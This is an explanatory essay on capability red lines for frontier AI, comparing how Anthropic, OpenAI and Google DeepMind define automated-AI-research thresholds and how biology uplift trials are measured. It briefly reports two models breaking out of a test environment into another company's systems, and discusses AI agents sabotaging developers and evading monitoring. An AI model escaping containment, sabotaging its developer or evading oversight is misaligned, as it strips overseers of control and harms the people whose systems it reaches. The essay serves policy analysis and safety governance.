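# Capability red lines for frontier AI, and why full automation of AI research is hard to define as one

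## What is a capability red line, and what makes one publicly legible?

A capability red line is a limit, set in advance, on what an AI system may be able to do, or on what people may use it for, unless its developer first meets agreed conditions. Scientists, companies and governments have proposed red lines for AI that helps novices build biological weapons, breaks into critical computer networks, or copies itself without permission. The most discussed candidate is automating AI research, where AI takes over designing, training and improving AI models.

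Capability red lines apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, sixteen companies adopted a definition of frontier AI in May 2024 as AI that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. Under both definitions, a model can stop being a frontier model because newer ones are better, even if its own abilities haven't changed.

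Most leading developers now have a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of AI ability to safeguards. A level that triggers a duty under such a policy is called a capability threshold. "Red line" is a looser term. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, use it to mean a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their example for self-improvement is conditional, though, because it would forbid only systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave their interviewees a weaker definition, a limit that should trigger a big response if someone crosses it.

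A red line can restrict a use or a capability. A ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI restricts a use, and it applies to people regardless of what the AI can do. A capability red line applies before anyone has misused the model, and it requires the developer to show that the model lacks the capability. Existing rules mostly restrict uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions on uses and 24 on capabilities. Only a fifth of the capability prohibitions are binding, and two fifths name a way to detect the capability.

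### Compute, capability and risk

Most proposed AI thresholds are based on one of three quantities: the computing power used to train the model, the capability of the finished model, or the risk it creates.

Training compute is the easiest to measure. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A company can calculate the figure before training starts, but can't tell from it whether the model is dangerous. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so a small model may have a harmful skill that a much larger one lacks. *Thresholds for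 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore recommends compute only as a first filter to identify models for closer study.

A capability threshold concerns what the model can do. The Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, or about one such failure per century for a fleet that flies ten million hours a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a similar limit for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given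 number of percentage points.

Risk thresholds are more principled, because whoever sets one has to say how much harm is too much. In the pathogen example, somebody has decided that the instructions are intolerable without saying what probability of an attack makes them so. Capability thresholds are easier to assess, because estimating risk depends on long accident records and well-understood failure modes. Aviation engineers have both, while AI developers have very little of either. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a company bound by a risk threshold has an incentive to underestimate its risks.

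Their solution is to use risk to set the capability threshold. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides what level of risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers apply in everyday decisions. Developers have been more willing to apply capability thresholds than to do the earlier steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that capability thresholds are still the usual method, and that they are often used with little attention to outside factors that change how much harm a given ability would do, such as who the attackers are.

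### If a model can do X, then Y must be in place

Company frameworks largely share the conditional form that Holden Karnofsky set out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

In Karnofsky's worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to extract the advice, and must store its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. People who disagree about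 the future can still agree on such a rule, because signing it requires little more than running tests from someone who thinks the ability is decades away.

Testing for X is the hard part, because a direct test would mean giving novices a laboratory and an AI adviser and waiting to see whether they built the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions in chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these very probably lacks X, but one that does well may still lack it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the safeguards become due when tests suggest that a model is close to X, without waiting for proof that it has X.

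The same capability can therefore have lines of different strength. For automated AI research, an early-warning threshold might require a company to test more often and start building safeguards once its models can finish week-long research tasks alone. A higher threshold, one that triggers safeguards, would let the company keep using the model only with security strong enough to prevent theft of its weights. A prohibition would bar everyone from training or running the system. News that a company has "crossed a red line" means little unless readers know which of these it crossed. Some published thresholds impose none of these requirements. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls its two thresholds communication tools and states that they are not triggers for action.

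### Four conditions of legibility

A red line can coordinate companies, governments and the public only if they all interpret it the same way. For that, outsiders must understand the wording, a stated measurement must determine whether the line has been crossed, someone other than the developer must be able to check the result, and everyone must know in advance what the consequence will be.

The European compute threshold comes close to meeting all four because it specifies a number, what to count, an authority to notify and a list of duties. But compute is the crudest guide to danger of the quantities above, so legibility alone does not make a good line.

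Field and colleagues quote a sentence from a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." One of their interviewees pointed out that any AI development involves some automatic optimisation, even by the compiler that turns program code into machine instructions, so it is unclear what counts as an AI system improving itself. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval are also unclear. For example, a manager could formally approve a thousand AI-written changes without reading them.

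Adding a measurement to a red line creates what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher told them that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A company can train a model to do well on a named test without giving it the broader ability that the test stands for, and a dangerous model may do badly on the same test for mundane reasons. This is a serious objection to relying on any single score, but a weaker argument for leaving the measurement out, because then whoever holds the evidence, usually the developer, decides whether the line has been crossed.

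The Seoul pledge requires that breaches of a threshold be assessable, but not that outsiders be able to assess them. Companies may withhold details from the public where disclosure would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, although they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Outside assessment matters more for automated research than for most dangers, because a company can use a model to automate research without releasing the model. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal.

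OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026 in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode did, and the experts could not settle the question from the policy and a public account of the incident alone.

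As for consequences, the Seoul signatories promised explicit procedures for a model that reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it at all. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. These gaps make a red line harder to measure, check and enforce.

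### Why automated AI research is a leading candidate

The case for a red line on automating AI research rests on what happens to human control when AI does most of the work, since the research is not dangerous in itself the way a biological weapon is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes leading companies as already using AI to speed up AI research.

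The worry starts from a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which each machine designs a better one. Clymer and colleagues describe two kinds of harm that could follow. The first arises because competition pushes companies to hand research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Staff then understand less about how each new model was developed, and mistakes, or sabotage by an agent with its own goals, become harder to find and undo. The second is that progress may speed up until safeguards and governments cannot keep up, which the paper calls adaptation lag. If AI compressed a year of progress into a month, a three-month safety review of a model would end three years' worth of progress after it began. Theft would also become more serious, because a stolen model could keep improving after it was taken.

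Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and adaptation lag came up in 17 interviews. These counts are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the 25 came from 182 people invited, and the interviewers found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Sixteen transcripts also contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and a shortage of compute was a common reason for expecting limits.

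The researchers also disagreed about whether a red line would help. One at a frontier company thought that AI research might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress needlessly. Several preferred mandatory reporting over a fixed limit. The CSET workshop reached no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off, and it warned that new data may not settle the question because the rival views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. Drawing a line now therefore requires guessing where the danger begins, but if we wait for agreement, the loop may already be running before there is a line.

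### From company policies to calls for pacing

The first company frameworks date from 2023, and six developers published safety policies for the AI Safety Summit in Britain that autumn (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Most of the companies then published frameworks, but as of January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red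 lines" by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. Its organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they want any treaty to include a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body.

In 2026 frontier AI companies began to call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following week OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International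 AI Watchdog*.

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories warn that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also do not say what level of automation should trigger a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that at "some point in the future" acceleration "may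 be so high" that the world will need to act.

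## What lines have the AI companies drawn, and how have they changed?

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who signed the July letter, and all three companies had already written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety frameworks. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold four times since adopting it in October 2024 and recorded a reason each time, so its policy gives the fullest history of the problem.

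### Anthropic, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions that a model with those abilities would need. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was classed as ASL-2. The policy mentioned automated research only in a list of early guesses about ASL-4, which included a model whose weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development programme. Anthropic was worried that someone would steal such a model, and did not yet propose a way to measure the ability. It promised to pause training or delay release, at any level, whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures.

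Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 because of adaptation lag, and because AI that can advance AI research might give early warning that research in other fields could be automated. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, as judged by its performance on representative tasks, or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

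Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in method, which are converted into the extra compute that would have produced the same gain. Anthropic estimated that the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year between early 2018 and early 2024, and that better algorithms added another factor of 2.8 a year. It informally guessed that better techniques applied after the main training run added a further factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year. Two years at that pace gives 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A thousandfold increase within one year, observed or projected, would therefore cross the line.

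A model over the line needed at least the ASL-3 security standard, meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic expected to also require protection against states and a strong argument that the model would not pursue goals its developers never intended. Its early-warning threshold, called a checkpoint, was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model below the checkpoint needed no further testing for automated research.

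In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two to clarify which abilities called for more than ASL-3 protection. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used AI R&D-4 for automating the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the thousandfold acceleration. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument in which Anthropic would identify the most immediate risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, meant to prevent theft by states, and probably an affirmative case too. The definition of AI R&D-4 no longer included the phrase about representative tasks, which had been the only indication of how the threshold would be measured.

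Two months later, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from within rather than from theft. So in less than two years, Anthropic's concern had shifted from someone stealing a model to a model misbehaving inside the company. Securing the weights does little to prevent that, so most of the protection at AI R&D-4 had to come from the affirmative case.

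### Anthropic in 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

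Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops AI R&D-4 and keeps a single line for automated research, which a model crosses if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That line is the old AI R&D-5 without the thousandfold figure.

Anthropic changed the duties more than the wording, and now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model over the line, it plans to run research projects on much stronger security, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test the model's behaviour systematically, and write regular Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews. The more demanding requirement, now an industry recommendation, is that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause catastrophe, probably backed by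 security good enough to keep out state hackers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic no longer commits to an affirmative case or to a general pause, though it kept every protection already in place.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has a model over the line, or will soon have one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither case covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

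Readers soon noticed that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic chose the rate of progress and gave an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scaling is ninefold, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold scaling (9 × 9) in one year.

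The April version also brought back a replacement test, set far above the entry-level researcher. Models now cross the line if they could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five. They also cross it if the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic now compares this rate with the one it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research, instead of the rate from 2018 to 2024. Nobody can observe that expected rate once the whole company works with AI. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog, which surely include the switch from a historical baseline to a hypothetical one.

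Anthropic revised the new baseline within three months. The April wording could put the company over the line even if progress had not sped up. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools restored it, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, rules this case out. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic observed, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly. In a smaller change, the trend must now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" to it.

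Both changes make the line harder to cross but leave the duties unchanged. Anthropic justified them by saying that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and added that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is a separate dispute about whether progress has in fact doubled.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revision kept the "High" and "Critical" risk levels and removed "low" and "medium", which the company had not used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also moved self-improvement out of a broader category called model autonomy and into its own, because a rapid acceleration that is hard to track poses a distinct risk and needs different tests from, say, a model's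 ability to copy itself.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI then only has to meet its High security standard. It requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a model that reaches High in biology, but not one that reaches High in self-improvement. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning, by which point it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

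OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research, and it is defined by two indicators. The leading indicator, which should appear early, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also last for several months. Critics object that a warning at that point comes late.

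At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the most drastic consequence in any of these frameworks. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the length of the halt depends on a standard that did not exist when OpenAI wrote the rule. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but it must first confirm the facts rigorously, admit the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

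OpenAI tracks only risks that it considers measurable, and it generally runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence, and the company's leadership decides. But the framework does not name a test for the research assistant or the research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly argues that OpenAI should supply a criterion for "superhuman" if it means more than outperforming people at some narrow tasks, which models already do.

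On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for handling the most serious risks. The new document has three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical definitions for biological weapons and cyberattacks almost word for word. It does not repeat the definitions for self-improvement, and places that risk under "loss of control". Tier 2 of that category describes a model broadly equivalent to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, and tier 3 describes a model superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects. Neither tier mentions researchers, 2024 or the speed of progress.

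The loss-of-control tiers also combine ability with stealth. A tier 3 model must be able to evade control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. A research agent better than any human but easy to monitor would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework, yet would meet only part of the tier 3 description. The document written for regulators mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use, where automated research would take place, only in some cases and only for risks from models getting around oversight.

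### The lines side by side

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework recommends stronger security for the automation level and extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use at both levels.

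In the table, "empty" means that the company's text specifies nothing.

| Company and line | Wording | Baseline year | Measurement named | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement (July 2026) | Models could substitute for all research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Empty | Empty | Security research, logging, behaviour tests, reviewed Risk Reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
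| Anthropic, acceleration (July 2026) | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | No year; the fastest extended progress before significant AI contributions, and the rate expected without them | "Aggregate capabilities", with no index specified | Same as for replacement |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Equal to a mid-career research engineer assistant for every researcher | 2024 | Empty | High security standard |
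| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Empty | Empty | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 | Calendar time per model generation; "generation" defined only by example | Same as for the leading indicator |
| OpenAI, loss of control, tier 3 (May 2026) | Superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects, and able to evade monitoring | Empty | Empty | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
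| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | "Historical rates", no year | Empty | Stronger security; safety review that includes large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Empty | Empty | Still stronger security; the same review |

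The companies' lines are far apart. Suppose a company's AI progress runs at three times its earlier pace for a year, and everyone agrees that automation is the reason. The company has crossed Anthropic's line but is well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. Nobody could tell whether it had reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level, because Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially". The consequences also differ. Anthropic's line is easier than OpenAI's to cross by speed alone, and crossing it leads mainly to research projects and reports, while crossing OpenAI's requires a halt.

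Even if the companies agreed on a factor, they would still get different answers because their baselines differ. OpenAI's baseline is one fixed calendar year. Anthropic's depends partly on an estimate of how fast the company would be moving without AI, which can change whenever it revises its view of how much AI contributes.

Most of the empty cells are in the measurement column, and at Anthropic this was a deliberate choice. In 2023 the company defined one of its ASL-3 triggers, early signs that a model could replicate itself, as a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks. In October 2024 it stopped fixing tests in advance, arguing that such tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Instead it required a reasoned case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In the 2026 versions,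 Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a line. That is a reasonable view of the science, but outsiders can no longer check the result against a test that the company named in advance.

### Do companies move the line as models approach it?

The events of February 2026 look bad for Anthropic. It reported that it could barely rule out AI R&D-4, and within two weeks it replaced that line with the higher of its two old ones. It raised the line again in its July revision.

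Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model showed early signs of self-replication. The October 2024 version made this a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not need ASL-3. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The following month, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the need for a wider response does not excuse OpenAI from making its own. The removal does not show that any model was close to the persuasion line.

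Anthropic (2026) gave its defence in the announcement of version 3.0, saying that its pre-set capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of testing was not good enough to settle whether a model had passed one. In its main example, biology, Claude models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company argued that when it is this unclear whether a model has passed a threshold, it has little evidence to persuade governments or competitors to act.

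That is a good reason to replace the wording of AI R&D-4, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic put nothing in its place at a similar level. The February text says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter duties might be sensible, and the July text repeats this without adding any for automated research. Ambiguity doesn't explain the weaker duties either, since a company can improve a measure and keep the obligation attached to it. Anthropic defended the weaker duties by arguing that if one developer pauses while others race ahead, the least careful companies set the pace, and that the strongest protections may be impossible for a single company to build. Both arguments would apply even if the threshold could be measured perfectly.

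Version 3.0 kept some of the old duty under a new threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". The threshold covers models that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive systems, and that could sabotage the company if they turned against it. A model can reach this threshold long before it doubles the speed of research. Anthropic commits to using its Risk Reports to describe such models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. This covers much of what the affirmative case would have contained, but it leaves out the obligation to show that the risk was acceptable, which was the most important part.

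Not every revision has favoured the companies. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons, which had covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams. A model must now be able to stand in for scarce world-class specialists, which is harder to reach. But the threshold now includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one applied only to far more destructive weapons. Companies have also acted when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a line. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and describes its practice in unclear cases as precautionary. OpenAI has announced that it could not rule out that a new model had Critical cyber capabilities, a level whose definition carries the threat of a halt. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, only High.

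The record therefore supports a narrower criticism than the usual one, which is that companies have tended to loosen or postpone lines that carry an expensive or open-ended duty. They have kept, and sometimes enforced, lines that required measures they could afford, such as better filters and tighter security. Williams and Freund describe the incentive behind this. If crossing a threshold would require very costly safeguards or even a pause, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. They think it is better for Anthropic to be candid about what it will do than to retain a promise it would break, and they doubted that it would ever have paused. The drawback is that if crossing a line has few consequences, a company can report the crossing honestly but then has to do very little about it.

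## Why do phrases like "substantial uplift" fail as a basis for coordination?

Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on the word "substantially", and AI policies on dangerous weapons use similar wording. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it, and the thresholds in these policies are met when someone judges the uplift "substantial", "significant" or "material". Researchers have run controlled trials of uplift in biology, so biology offers good evidence of what happens when people try to base a decision on such a phrase.

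Applying the phrase "substantial uplift" requires first deciding whose performance counts, because a model may help a novice a great deal but be useless to a virologist, or the reverse. It also requires specifying the task, since answering questions about a laboratory procedure is a different skill from carrying it out.

Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Testers usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept this baseline for attackers with little training, but suggest adding specialist textbooks and documents that are not online when the attacker is skilled. They also warn against comparing a new model only with existing ones. If five successive models each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.4 over the one before,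 together they raise it more than fivefold, yet none of them breaks a rule against doubling the previous model's rate.

Even "the internet" is no longer a fixed comparison, since ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy dealt with this by specifying the web as it was around 2023. Researchers who run trials today have to remove AI from the control group's internet access, so they compare the model with a version of the internet that most people no longer use.

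### The same result in different units

Suppose one model raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous task from 2% to 6%, and another raises the share who complete a different task from 40% to 70%. The success rate triples in the first case, a gain of 4 percentage points, and rises by a factor of 1.75 in the second, a gain of 30 points. A threshold of doubling the success rate would catch only the first model, and a threshold of adding 25 points would catch only the second. Statisticians often compare odds instead, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rise by a factor of 3.1 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so a threshold of tripling the odds would catch both.

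There are reasons to use either unit. Counting points reflects how many more people succeed. If a thousand people attempt each task, the first model produces 40 extra successes and the second 300. But a points rule can miss large relative increases when success is rare. From a baseline of 2%, a model would not reach a 25-point line until 27% of people succeeded, more than thirteen times as many as before, which is very late for a task that could start a pandemic. A "double" rule fails at high baselines, because no model can double a success rate that is already above 50%.

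Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did choose a unit and a number. They propose that a model presents an intolerable risk if it adds at least 25 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The same applies if it adds 25 points to the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, scored from 0 to 100. For other kinds of score, the threshold is halfway between the performance of an unaided non-expert and that of an expert, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

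That is far easier to check than "substantial", although the choice of clause can still decide the result. If non-experts score 20% and experts 50%, a model that raises non-experts to 36% closes more than half the gap but adds only 16 points. It would pass under the 25-point clause and fail under the halfway clause. The proposal also defines "substantial" in general as "something greater than detectable", and a gain of two points would be detectable in a large enough trial.

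A footnote in the proposal records a disagreement over which of two levels of the same danger counts as "substantial". Anthropic had described two lines for weapons, a yellow one at a 25-point gain in accuracy and a red one at which a non-expert reaches expert level. Raman and colleagues treat the yellow line as roughly "substantial" and the red line as "severe", whereas Anthropic had used "substantial lowering of barriers" for the red line.

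The paper proposes a line at a model that "substantially accelerates" research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields. It sketches a more precise version, in which the model speeds up machine-learning development "by y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%", but it gives no values for y or z.

### Two trials, two conclusions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift, which ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google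 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished them, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. The researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work.

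*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested models of the same generation and concluded that they gave novices "substantial uplift". Its 57 participants solved biology problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Only the 47 with a technical background were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two. The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, which is about 3.4 times as high and a gain of about 12 percentage points.

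| Case | Success without and with AI | Ratio | Points | Odds ratio | "Double" | "25 points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, hard task | 2% to 6% | 3 | +4 | 3.1 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Invented, easier task | 40% to 70% | 1.75 | +30 | 3.5 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% to 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% to 68.8% | 1.2 | +14 | 1.8 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
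| Zhang and colleagues, all problems | About 5% to 17% | 3.4 | +12 | 4.2 | Crossed | Not crossed |

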